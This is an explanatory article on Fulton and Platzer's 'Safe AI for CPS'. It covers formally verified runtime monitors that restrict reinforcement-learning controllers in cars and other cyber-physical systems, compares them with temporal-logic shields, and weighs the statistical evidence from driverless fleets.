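# Nathan Fulton and André Platzer's "Safe AI for CPS": the case for verifying learning systems

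## What does the paper argue, and why is testing alone said to be insufficient?

*Safe AI for CPS* by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer is a 2018 paper on the safety of machines that learn part of their behaviour. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls physical motion or processes, such as cars, drones, trains and aircraft. Fulton and Platzer, both then computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote it by invitation for the International Test Conference, a meeting of engineers who test electronic systems. They argue that testing alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe. In their scheme, a computer-checked proof determines which actions the car may take, and a learning program chooses among them.

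Fulton earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Platzer's Logical Systems Lab and was a core developer of KeYmaera X, a program for building and checking proofs about cyber-physical systems. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile *Nathan Fulton* also lists research posts there and at Amazon Web Services. Fulton now manages work on AI models for code and structured data, according to IBM Research's page *Nathan Fulton*.

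### The software of a self-driving car

Fulton and Platzer use the self-driving car as their main example and divide its planning and control software into layers. The top layer, a route planner, chooses a way through the road network to the destination. Below it, the behavioural layer identifies the car's situation, such as following a lane, changing lanes, negotiating an intersection or parking, and switches between these modes. A local motion planner then takes a short-range goal, such as a left turn, and produces instructions for the low-level controller, which continually adjusts the engine and brakes. The controller needs an estimate of the car's current state, which comes from perception, the software that interprets cameras and other sensors. The paper's guarantees do not cover perception.

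Learning can be used at several of these layers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to choose actions that earn more over the long run. The problem is usually described by four parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *R* that assigns a number to each step from one state to the next, and a function *E* that gives the next state for each action taken in each state. If chance is involved, *E* gives a probability for each possible next state, and the four parts form a Markov decision process. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

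Formal verification begins with an environment model, the equations and assumptions that describe how the physical world responds to the controller. In Fulton and Platzer's model of a car on a straight road, position changes at the rate of the velocity, and velocity changes at the rate of the chosen acceleration plus a disturbance of any value between a fixed minimum and maximum. An engineer then states a requirement, such as that the car always stays behind an obstacle, and proves that the control software meets it in every situation the model allows. A computer checks each step of the proof. Fulton and Platzer use differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations.

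The checking program could itself contain mistakes. Platzer addressed this in an interview with Creighton (2018), *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, saying that the correctness of a verdict depends on about 2,000 lines of code in KeYmaera X, compared with some 66,000 in its predecessor.

### The argument

"Safe AI for CPS" concludes that designers should combine proof with learning. If a machine can kill people, the public needs strong evidence that it is safe before relying on it. Test-driving it and counting accidents cannot provide that evidence at a feasible cost. A proof can rule out whole kinds of failure at the design stage because it covers every behaviour of the environment model, including the rare ones. But proof works best on simple, predictable systems, and driving on open roads requires the flexibility that learning provides.

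Fulton and Platzer propose using verification alongside testing. Verification, they write, "reduces this testing burden by ruling out large classes of errant behavior". If engineers can prove that a car with brakes of a certain strength stops in time, they don't have to test every combination of speed and distance, but they still have to measure how strong the brakes are.

### How many miles would be enough?

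Fulton and Platzer call it "completely infeasible" to establish the statistical safety of self-driving cars by testing. They cite *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The difficulty is that human drivers rarely kill anyone in a given mile. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

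Suppose that a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If *R* is the chance of completing one mile without a death, the chance of completing *n* such miles is *R*ⁿ. The confidence *C* that the fleet is at least as reliable as *R* is then 1 − *R*ⁿ, and solving for the distance gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If a death occurred during the test, the required mileage would increase.

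Real fleets do have accidents, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its own death rate. To pin the rate down to within 20%, at 95% confidence, an analyst has to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles. A further calculation concerns a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers and wants to demonstrate it, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would occupy the hundred cars for about five centuries. The requirements for injuries and crashes are far lower:

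| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

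The distance also depends heavily on how much better the fleet is. If *A* is the improvement and *H* the human rate per mile, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the bottom row comes to

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² × *H*).

Demonstrating a 5% improvement in the death rate would take an estimated 215 billion miles of driving, compared with about 1.1 billion for a 50% improvement, so small gains are almost impossible to demonstrate this way.

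Fulton and Platzer's phrase "completely infeasible" is therefore more accurate for deaths than for injuries. Kalra and Paddock also did not conclude that developers need proofs in particular. They listed simulation, accelerated testing, scenario tests and pilot studies alongside mathematical modelling, and warned that uncertainty might remain even after all of these. Their report supports the claim that test driving alone is not enough, but the case for proofs has to rest on what proofs can do that those other methods cannot.

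### What driverless fleets have shown since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove roughly 50 million of those miles between April and June, since Quartz (2026) put the total through March at over 220 million. RAND's imaginary fleet of a hundred cars would have needed more than two years to drive those 50 million miles.

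Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and weights the human figures towards the districts where its own cars drive most. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had roughly 180 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

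The company calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal regulators require and publishes the data for others to check. Outside researchers have also found a reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles.

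This is enough to show that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The 2018 premise is therefore no longer true of every kind of harm.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its total is just under RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, which assumes that nobody dies along the way. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would still have about a 5% chance of causing none. If Waymo's cars had half the human death rate, the company would need 1.1 billion miles to show it by RAND's formula. That would take roughly four more years at the pace of spring 2026, or less if the fleet keeps growing. For now,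 Waymo cites simulations in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could demonstrate before releasing cars to the public. Waymo collected its evidence with cars that were already driving themselves in traffic, so the figures could not have informed the decision to put the first of those cars on the road.

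The results also come from a limited set of places. Quartz noted that analysts see it as a limitation that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets appreciable snow. Results can also differ between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presented Austin as an exception to the insurance institute's result, while Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two comparisons cover different mileage, and a favourable average across cities does not show that the cars are safer in any one of them, let alone in a city where they have never driven.

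### When the software changes

Mileage is also weak as evidence because makers keep changing the software as the miles accumulate. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a paper for a 2019 workshop, considered this problem more important than the number of miles. They argued that if the case for safety is purely statistical, "even slight modifications must trigger a complete recertification", because the old miles were driven with a different system. They cited the fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX and of an Uber test car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original. These examples illustrate the danger more than they establish it, because the paper mentions them in a single sentence and doesn't trace how a modification led to each accident.

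Under the rule, a single release of Waymo's software would need about sixteen months to complete RAND's 275 million miles at the company's spring 2026 pace, and Waymo could not change the software during that time. For crashes with serious injuries, the same formula gives about 14 million miles, based on how often human drivers have such crashes in Waymo's cities, and the fleet covers that distance in less than a month. Recertification by mileage has therefore become conceivable for serious injuries, provided that the public accepts sharing the road with each new release while it accumulates the miles.

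Waymo does not do this. Its published comparison pools the driverless miles from all releases, so strictly speaking it describes a series of versions rather than the one on the road today. The company replies that safety researchers often pool data, for example when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. It approves each new release separately, using a set of tests with fixed acceptance criteria and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. Fulton and colleagues object to certification by statistics alone, so their objection does not fully apply to a developer who works this way. It does mean that the decision about a new release depends mainly on the tests and the safety case, with the mileage as a later check.

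Fulton and Platzer's guarantee holds for any policy the program learns, so an engineer can retrain the policy without a new proof. But the guarantee depends on the environment model, and a change to the machine can make that model inaccurate. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it had begun autonomous driving in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. A car with different brakes needs different numbers in its model, and someone has to show that the proof still covers them.

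### What a proof adds

Fulton and Platzer want a safety proof to consider everything that can happen, however unlikely, whereas a statistical test samples what usually happens. Their example is a disturbance with a probability of 5%. They think it can't safely be ignored, because it might still occur at some point in a long drive. A simple calculation supports their point. If a dangerous gust has an independent 5% chance of occurring in each ten-minute period, a car that drives for ten hours has a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

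Fulton and Platzer make their argument on the condition that probabilistic answers about safety are not enough. Many people would say they are enough for road traffic. Society already tolerates a known rate of deaths from human drivers, and a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes would be a large improvement, with or without a proof. The case for covering every possibility is stronger where a single failure kills hundreds of people, or where there is no long record of ordinary operation.

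Verification covers every possibility, but it also has drawbacks. One, according to Platzer's conference slides, also titled *Safe AI for CPS*, is that it establishes what is safe but not what is useful. For example, the model of the car on a straight road allows it to brake at any time and to accelerate when there is room, so a car that always brakes would satisfy the proof without ever reaching its destination. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, finds effective policies without needing a complete model but offers no strong guarantees about them.

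The slides illustrate the value of proof with ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the collision-avoidance system now in aircraft. Its designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, divided the possible encounters into a grid and computed approximately the best advice for each grid point. They stored the results in tables, where the system looks up an advisory for the pilot, such as "do not climb". For each advisory, Platzer's group worked out the region of encounters in which following it is safe, and proved the result in KeYmaera X.

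Comparing the tables with these regions revealed a fault. In one encounter, ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb, and a pilot who obeys collides with the other aircraft, when continuing unchanged or climbing at 1,500 feet per minute would have avoided the collision. A table that gives good advice on average can contain such a case, and a tester finds it only by trying that encounter or a very similar one.

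ACAS X was a finished table, so researchers could compare it with the safe regions offline. Because a controller that is still learning has no finished table to compare, Fulton and Platzer place the check inside the running machine, where it screens the available actions before the learning program chooses one.

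## How does a proof limit what a learning controller may do?

Before each decision, the machine needs a quick test of which actions are permitted. Fulton and Platzer derive this test from a proof. An engineer first proves that a simple control program is safe. KeYmaera X then turns the program and its environment model into formulas that the machine can evaluate using its latest measurements.

### The safety claim

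Fulton and Platzer state the claim in differential dynamic logic (dL), in the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}∗] safe

*Init* describes the states in which the machine may start, *ctrl* is the control program, *plant* is the differential equations for the motion, and *safe* is the requirement. The star means that control and motion alternate for any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the machine starts in a state allowed by *init*, *safe* holds after any number of rounds, whatever the controller and the physical world do within the limits of the model.

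A dL program may offer a choice between two actions without any rule for choosing. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommends leaving such choices open even where an engineer could be precise, because a model in which a car "accelerates or brakes" is easier to reason about than one that includes gears and passenger comfort. Open choices also leave room for learning, because if both options are safe, so is any program that picks between them.

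KeYmaera X proves a claim by breaking it into smaller ones. One of its axioms replaces a claim about a program that may do α or β with two claims, one about α and one about β. Eventually only formulas of real arithmetic remain, which a computer can in principle decide. No algorithm can settle every dL claim, however, so engineers often have to guide the proof. The correctness of the result depends on a small core of KeYmaera X's code and also on Mathematica or Z3, the outside programs that handle the final arithmetic. Platzer describes a way to check their answers independently, but it works in practice only for problems of medium complexity.

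### A car and an obstacle

Fulton and Platzer consider a car at position *p* moving at speed *v* on a straight road, with a stationary obstacle ahead at position *o*. In each round the car either accelerates at rate *A* or brakes at rate *B*, while a disturbance adds at most *d*max to its acceleration. The controller acts again after at most *T* seconds. The car must stay short of the obstacle, so *p* < *o*.

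The car may brake as long as the gap is longer than its worst-case braking distance:

*o* − *p* > *v*² / (2(*B* − *d*max))

To accelerate, it needs enough room to do so for *T* seconds and still stop afterwards:

*o* − *p* > *vT* + (*A* + *d*max)*T*²/2 + (*v* + (*A* + *d*max)*T*)² / (2(*B* − *d*max))

Both conditions come from the paper's controller monitor. The paper's listing of the control program omits *o* from the acceleration test, apparently by mistake.

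The paper gives no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s², with a disturbance of at most 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. Braking then requires a gap of more than 40 metres, and accelerating requires more than about 56.6 metres. The learner may therefore choose either action at 60 metres but may only brake at 50 metres.

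If the car accelerated anyway when it was 50 metres from the obstacle, it could be travelling at 21.5 m/s half a second later. It would then need 46.2 metres to stop but have only 39.6, and would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s. Without the disturbance, it would have stopped with 3 metres to spare, so the condition sometimes forbids an action that would have been harmless.

The example also shows why the car can't just monitor the requirement *p* < *o*, which would remain true for the 50 metres between the fatal decision and the collision. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) make the same point about a water tank, where a monitor would detect an overflow too late to prevent it.

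### Turning the proof into monitors

The proof covers a model, while the real controller is a learned program that nobody has verified. ModelPlex, which is part of KeYmaera X, connects the two while the machine is running. It starts from the question of whether the model has any run that leads from one state of the machine to the next. dL can express this because it has angle brackets for "some run" as well as square brackets for "every run". If the machine starts in a permitted state and the model has such a run for every step, the safety proof covers everything the machine has done.

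A moving car can't evaluate the question in that form, since the formula still contains a loop, open choices and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore simplifies the formula in advance, by proof. It replaces the loop with a single round, converts assignments and tests into arithmetic, and solves the differential equations where it can. The prover removes the resulting conditions that are always true. The rest depend on what the car will measure, and they become the monitor. The simplification never makes the monitor more lenient than the model, but it may make it stricter, which leads to false alarms. At runtime the car only has to insert its measurements, which takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

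ModelPlex derives the controller monitor by setting the motion's duration to zero, which leaves only the control decision. For the car, this monitor consists of the two conditions on the gap, each tied to its action, and a check that the controller hasn't changed any other quantity.

The model monitor also checks the motion. After *t* seconds of acceleration with disturbance *d*, the speed must equal *v* + (*A* + *d*)*t*, the position must equal *p* + *vt* + (*A* + *d*)*t*²/2, and the obstacle must not have moved. If the car in the example accelerates from 20 m/s and its measured speed is 23 m/s half a second later, no permitted disturbance can explain the reading, so the monitor evaluates to false. It also evaluates to false if the obstacle is a parked car that pulls away.

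Real sensor readings would almost never satisfy exact equations, so Mitsch and Platzer let engineers include measurement errors and disturbances in the model as ranges. In *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), they extended the method to systems whose state the controller can only partly observe. Another difficulty is that computers have to round the real numbers the monitors use. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generated machine code from verified models, with a proof for each stage, and tested the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware.

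### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, built the monitors into a learning algorithm called Justified Speculative Control (JSC). JSC needs only two functions from the learner, one that chooses an action from a list and one that updates the learner after the result, so it works with any reinforcement learning method. Each round proceeds as follows:

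1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the current state. In the first round there is no last action, and the check passes automatically.
2. If the check passes, JSC runs every action through the controller monitor and keeps those that pass. If the check fails, JSC keeps all the actions, because the proof no longer applies.
3. The learner chooses an action from the remaining list.
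4. The machine carries out the action and observes the new state and the reward.
5. The learner updates its estimates.

Mitsch and Platzer's original design instead lets the controller choose first and replaces a rejected choice with a fail-safe action. An engineer could also train the learner without monitors and add them only when the machine goes into service. Platzer warns that such a learner may perform poorly because it has not trained under the restrictions. A learner trained with monitors gets immediate feedback that an action is dangerous, so it doesn't have to trace a crash back to an earlier decision. But it may come to rely on the monitors, and it learns nothing about behaviour outside the proven-safe region.

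### Why the learner stays safe

The safety theorem for JSC states that if the model is accurate, every state the machine reaches during and after training satisfies the requirement. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted step can break. For the car, the invariant is that the gap exceeds the worst-case braking distance.

The invariant holds at the start because *init* includes it. In each round, the controller monitor allows only actions that the verified control program could have taken, and if the model is accurate, it includes the motion that follows. Each round of learning is therefore a round of {ctrl; plant}, and the engineer has already proved that every such round preserves the invariant. In the example, a car that starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle needs 40 metres to stop. Half a second later, after braking against the largest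 disturbance, it has 40.6 metres left and needs 30.6. Finally, the invariant implies safety because a car whose gap exceeds its braking distance can't have reached the obstacle.

The argument doesn't depend on how the learner chooses. One that picked permitted actions at random would be just as safe.

The proof's guarantee depends on three assumptions. One is that the model is accurate, meaning that it allows everything the real environment does. The model may allow much more, so an engineer can make this assumption safer by widening the range of disturbances, but this makes the car more cautious. With a disturbance of up to 3 m/s², the car in the example would need 66.7 metres to brake and 95 to accelerate. The model also includes the reaction time, so a computer that responds too slowly violates it.

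JSC also assumes that the learner observes the entire state directly, including the obstacle's position, but a car with cameras has to estimate it.

The last assumption is that at least one action always passes the controller monitor. The car meets this assumption because braking passes whenever the invariant holds. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers would have to find another action that is always safe. If no permitted action is left, the learning process in the formal version of JSC ends and the theorem still holds, but a real machine would keep moving.

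### A cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on a simulated adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the car ahead. The state was the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The car behind could brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed constant. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state.

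In this experiment the simulated cars behaved as the model said they would. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking would end in a crash. They counted how often the car crashed, lost track of the leader by braking too much, or held a steady distance:

| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
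|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

JSC never crashed, as the theorem predicts. But after 100,000 steps it fell behind from 96% of the starting states and drove properly from fewer than 4%. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* says in its text that JSC had "significantly fewer fall-behind states" than ordinary Q-learning, but its table shows more than five times as many.

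Fulton and Platzer are right that JSC reached more steady states than Q-learning, 473 compared with 72, but the evidence for their conclusion that it learns more efficiently is weak. Among the runs that didn't crash, 3.7% of JSC's and 3.1% of Q-learning's were steady, and after 10,000 steps Q-learning had the higher share. Ordinary Q-learning was also a poor baseline. After 100,000 steps it still crashed from 82% of the starting states, barely better than after 1,000, so it had hardly learned the task.

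JSC prevented about 10,500 crashes, but the number of runs in which the car fell behind rose by almost as much. Fulton and Platzer point out that their model permits a controller that always widens the gap, and the learned policy nearly did that. Good driving has to come from the reward and the training, or from a further requirement. In *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek made comfort a separate goal. They combined a replaceable controller for comfort with a provably correct one for safety.

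### Shields from temporal logic

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a similar filter at about the same time in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They place a program called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions, as JSC does, or corrects an unsafe choice after the learner makes it.

The requirement is a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. Such a formula can, for example, forbid a controller from choosing the same action in three consecutive states, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. An algorithm treats control as a game in which the environment may make any move that the abstraction allows. It finds the states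 from which the controller can always avoid breaking the requirement, and the shield permits only actions that lead to those states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the algorithm produced a shield in less than a second. The shield won't open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

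The monitor for Mitsch and Platzer's water tank allows any net inflow up to (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *m* is the capacity, *x* the current level and ε the longest time between control decisions. One proof covers tanks of every size and any rate of flow. The shield applies to only one tank, with a valve that is either open or closed, and another tank would need a new calculation. But the three-second rule is easy to write in temporal logic, while an engineer working in dL would have to add a clock to the program.

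Fulton and Platzer accept that temporal logic expresses many planning constraints concisely. Their objection is that it can't describe continuous motion, which limits its use for cars and other physical machines. They propose three criteria for safe AI in such systems:

- Engineers should be able to state their assumptions about the environment in a simple and familiar form, preferably as differential equations and ordinary programs.
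- These assumptions should be easy to combine when a machine switches between behaviours, such as following a lane and parking.
- A formal proof should connect the monitors, the safety requirement and the environmental assumptions, even for nonlinear systems.

Fulton and Platzer support the first criterion by arguing that a machine can't detect a departure from its model unless the model is explicit. But a shield has an explicit model too. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the shield enters a special state that reveals the error. It misses any deviation too small to show up in its coarse categories.

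Alshiekh and colleagues also have good reasons for keeping the model coarse, since precise models of the physical world are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use. The computation needed to build a shield depends only on the requirement and the abstraction, so the engineer can ignore everything about the machine that doesn't affect safety. In one experiment, a simulated car with a neural network learned to drive around a block. Its shield used only information about which walls were less than 60 pixels away, and took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

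Temporal logic can also be applied to physical systems. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, wrote a temporal-logic requirement based on industry standards for cruise control and developed two methods for producing controllers that provably meet it. Researchers have since extended shields to cyber-physical systems too, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites work on this by Wu and colleagues.

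Fulton and Platzer's third criterion is the most serious challenge to shielding. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield works if the abstraction covers everything the environment can do, but they leave it to the engineer to ensure this. Their simulated car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees, so its turning circle has a radius of about 23 pixels, and a warning at 60 pixels leaves plenty of room. That calculation is much harder for a real car with worn brakes on a wet road, and dL allows an engineer to prove the result from the equations of motion. Both methods still rely on an accurate model. Alshiekh and colleagues call this reliance the main downside of their approach and consider it unavoidable, since no filter can identify unsafe actions without some information about their consequences.

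## What happens when the model behind the proof is wrong?

Suppose an engineer proves the car safe assuming its brakes deliver 6 m/s², but they have worn and now deliver only 4. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 50 metres from an obstacle. Under the model, it needs 40 metres to stop against the largest disturbance, so the controller monitor permits braking. With the worn brakes, the car slows at only 3 m/s² against the same disturbance and needs 66.7 metres, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s after braking the whole way.

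JSC's safety theorem doesn't cover this car, because the theorem's proof proceeds round by round and assumes that every motion fits the model. One motion that doesn't fit could leave the car closer to the obstacle than its braking distance, so the proof no longer applies to later rounds, even if the model is accurate from then on.

The model monitor detects the fault too late for the car to stop before the obstacle. After half a second of braking, the car is travelling at 18.5 m/s, but the model allows at most 17.5 m/s. By then the obstacle is 40.4 metres away and the car needs 57 metres to stop. Because the monitor checks motion that has already happened, it can't prevent the first violation.

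### Why JSC then permits any action

Once the model monitor fails, JSC stops filtering actions. The controller monitor comes from the same model, so it no longer reliably separates safe actions from unsafe ones and may block the only action that would avoid a crash. In their 2018 talk slides, Fulton and Platzer illustrate this with a vehicle that can brake, accelerate or turn. The model predicts that an action is safe, but the action ends in a crash. If the car with worn brakes could also swerve, its controller monitor might block the swerve because swerving fails a test in the model, even though braking can no longer prevent a crash.

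Although this is a good reason to distrust the monitor, it gives little reason to trust the learner. The learner has trained mostly in situations that fit the model, so JSC gives it the most freedom in situations where it has little experience. An inaccurate model may also still be roughly right. For example, accelerating towards the obstacle is a bad idea however strong the brakes are, yet JSC permits it. JSC also considers only whether the monitor failed and ignores the direction of the error, although a car that slows less than expected plainly needs more caution.

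The alternative is to fall back on a cautious action, as in Mitsch and Platzer's original design. The proof behind that action depends on the same model, so the fallback has no guarantee either. But when a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, hard braking reduces the damage under almost any plausible model, so it is the better default there. JSC's free choice is easier to defend in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, or for a machine that has no such generally cautious action.

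A filter can also become stricter gradually. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, start from an approximate model and make the filter more conservative to account for local mismatch between the model and the robot. They tested the method on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, which learned safely with minimal human intervention.

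### Simulated position errors

To test JSC when its model was wrong, Fulton and Platzer made their cruise-control simulator move the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5%. They again ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, JSC's policy crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of those states, while ordinary Q-learning's crashed from 10,950, 10,546 and 10,561.

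The comparison with Q-learning shows little about model errors, since Q-learning crashed about as often without them. JSC's change from no crashes to a handful is more informative. The number stayed small partly because the car still fell behind under JSC's policy from at least 96% of the starting states, and a car that is far back has ample room for a jump of 2 units. The error was also mild, because the cars moved exactly as the model predicted between jumps, whereas worn brakes would make the model wrong every time the car braked.

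Fulton and Platzer also tried to guide the learner after a violation. They replaced the model monitor's true-or-false test with a number that measures how far the observed motion is from the predicted motion, and rewarded the learner for making that number small. They wanted to bring the car back into conditions that the model describes.

| Probability of a position error | Crashes with JSC | Crashes with the added reward |
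|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

A reduction from 41 to 34 is small. If the crashes were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

The reward can also encourage unsafe actions. The car with worn brakes departs from its model when it brakes but not when it accelerates, so a learner rewarded for matching the model could get more reward by accelerating towards the obstacle. In their 2019 workshop paper, Fulton and colleagues wrote that the method seems to work well when errors are small and intermittent, but that "it is not a particularly principled approach".

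### Learning from a video game

In the same paper, Fulton and colleagues tested other responses using the Atari game *Road Runner*, in which a bird collects seed while avoiding a car and a coyote. Their program, FOSSIL, locates the dangerous objects and blocks moves that a safety monitor rejects. Several researchers had suggested also penalizing such a program whenever it attempts a blocked move, so that it learns to avoid danger by itself. Fulton and colleagues found that the penalty lowered overall performance and did not steer the program away from unsafe states.

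The researchers then gave a modified version, FOSSIL+, a list of its possible actions and let it learn their effects. FOSSIL+ arrived at far better safety constraints than the ones they had derived from their assumptions about the game.

The researchers call these experiments exploratory. The penalty also differs from JSC's reward for returning to the model, so the penalty's failure is evidence against that reward only by analogy. Fulton and colleagues concluded that a machine should determine why its predictions were wrong, build a corrected model and derive new, provably correct control logic from it.

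### Keeping several models

"Safe AI for CPS" had already outlined a way to prepare for a wrong model. In model update learning, or µ-learning, an engineer supplies several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, developed the algorithm in full. It replaces the first two steps of JSC's round:

1. The algorithm checks the latest motion against the model monitor of every remaining candidate and discards the candidates that fail.
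2. It keeps only the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the candidates still left.

The learner then chooses one of these actions, and the round continues as in JSC.

Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the brakes slow the car at 4 or 6 m/s² and supplies a model for each. As before, the car accelerates at 2 m/s², its controller can switch between accelerating and braking every half second, and the disturbance lies between −1 and 1 m/s². The car starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 70 metres. It brakes for half a second at a measured 6 m/s², which leaves it at 17 m/s with a gap of about 60.8 metres.

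| Situation | Brakes in the model | Gap needed to brake | Gap needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 70 m from the obstacle | 4 m/s² | 66.7 m | 87.4 m |
| 20 m/s, 70 m from the obstacle | 6 m/s² | 40 m | 56.6 m |
| 17 m/s, 60.8 m from the obstacle | 4 m/s² | 48.2 m | 65.9 m |
| 17 m/s, 60.8 m from the obstacle | 6 m/s² | 28.9 m | 43.1 m |

At the start, only braking is safe under both models. Brakes of 4 m/s² could slow the car at no more than 5 m/s², even with the most helpful disturbance, so the measurement rules out the weak-brake model. The car may now accelerate, because it has 60.8 metres and needs only 43.1 metres under the strong-brake model. If the weak-brake model were still in the set, the car would have to keep braking.

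Each pessimistic candidate model also reduces the number of situations in which µ-learning can begin, because the method assumes that at least one action is always permitted. If the gap had been 60 metres, even braking would have failed the weak-brake model's monitor, and the car would have had no permitted action.

### The theorem and its main assumption

Fulton and Platzer prove that if one of the candidates is accurate, every state the machine reaches satisfies the safety requirement. An accurate model allows every motion that occurs, so the algorithm never discards it. Every action the learner takes must then pass that model's controller monitor, so the model's safety proof applies to the machine. The learner doesn't need to identify the accurate candidate, because a wrong one that remains only restricts the machine's actions further and doesn't make it unsafe.

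The assumption fails if, for example, the real brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², which the disturbance can shift to anything from 4 to 6 m/s². If the car first measures 5.5, it discards the weak-brake model and starts to rely on a guaranteed 5 m/s², when the real brakes guarantee only 4. If it later measures 4.5, it discards the strong-brake model too. With no models left, every action is trivially "safe under every remaining model", so the algorithm permits them all, just as JSC does. In "Safe AI for CPS", Fulton and Platzer suggest that the machine could then look for an unverified model that fits the observations, but only as a last resort.

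A faulty sensor reading can do similar damage. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and a sensor reports 17 m/s when the true speed is 18, the car discards the accurate model. The basic algorithm never restores a discarded model, so a single bad measurement can remove the guarantee. Building sensor errors into each model reduces this risk, but models that allow for more error are harder to tell apart.

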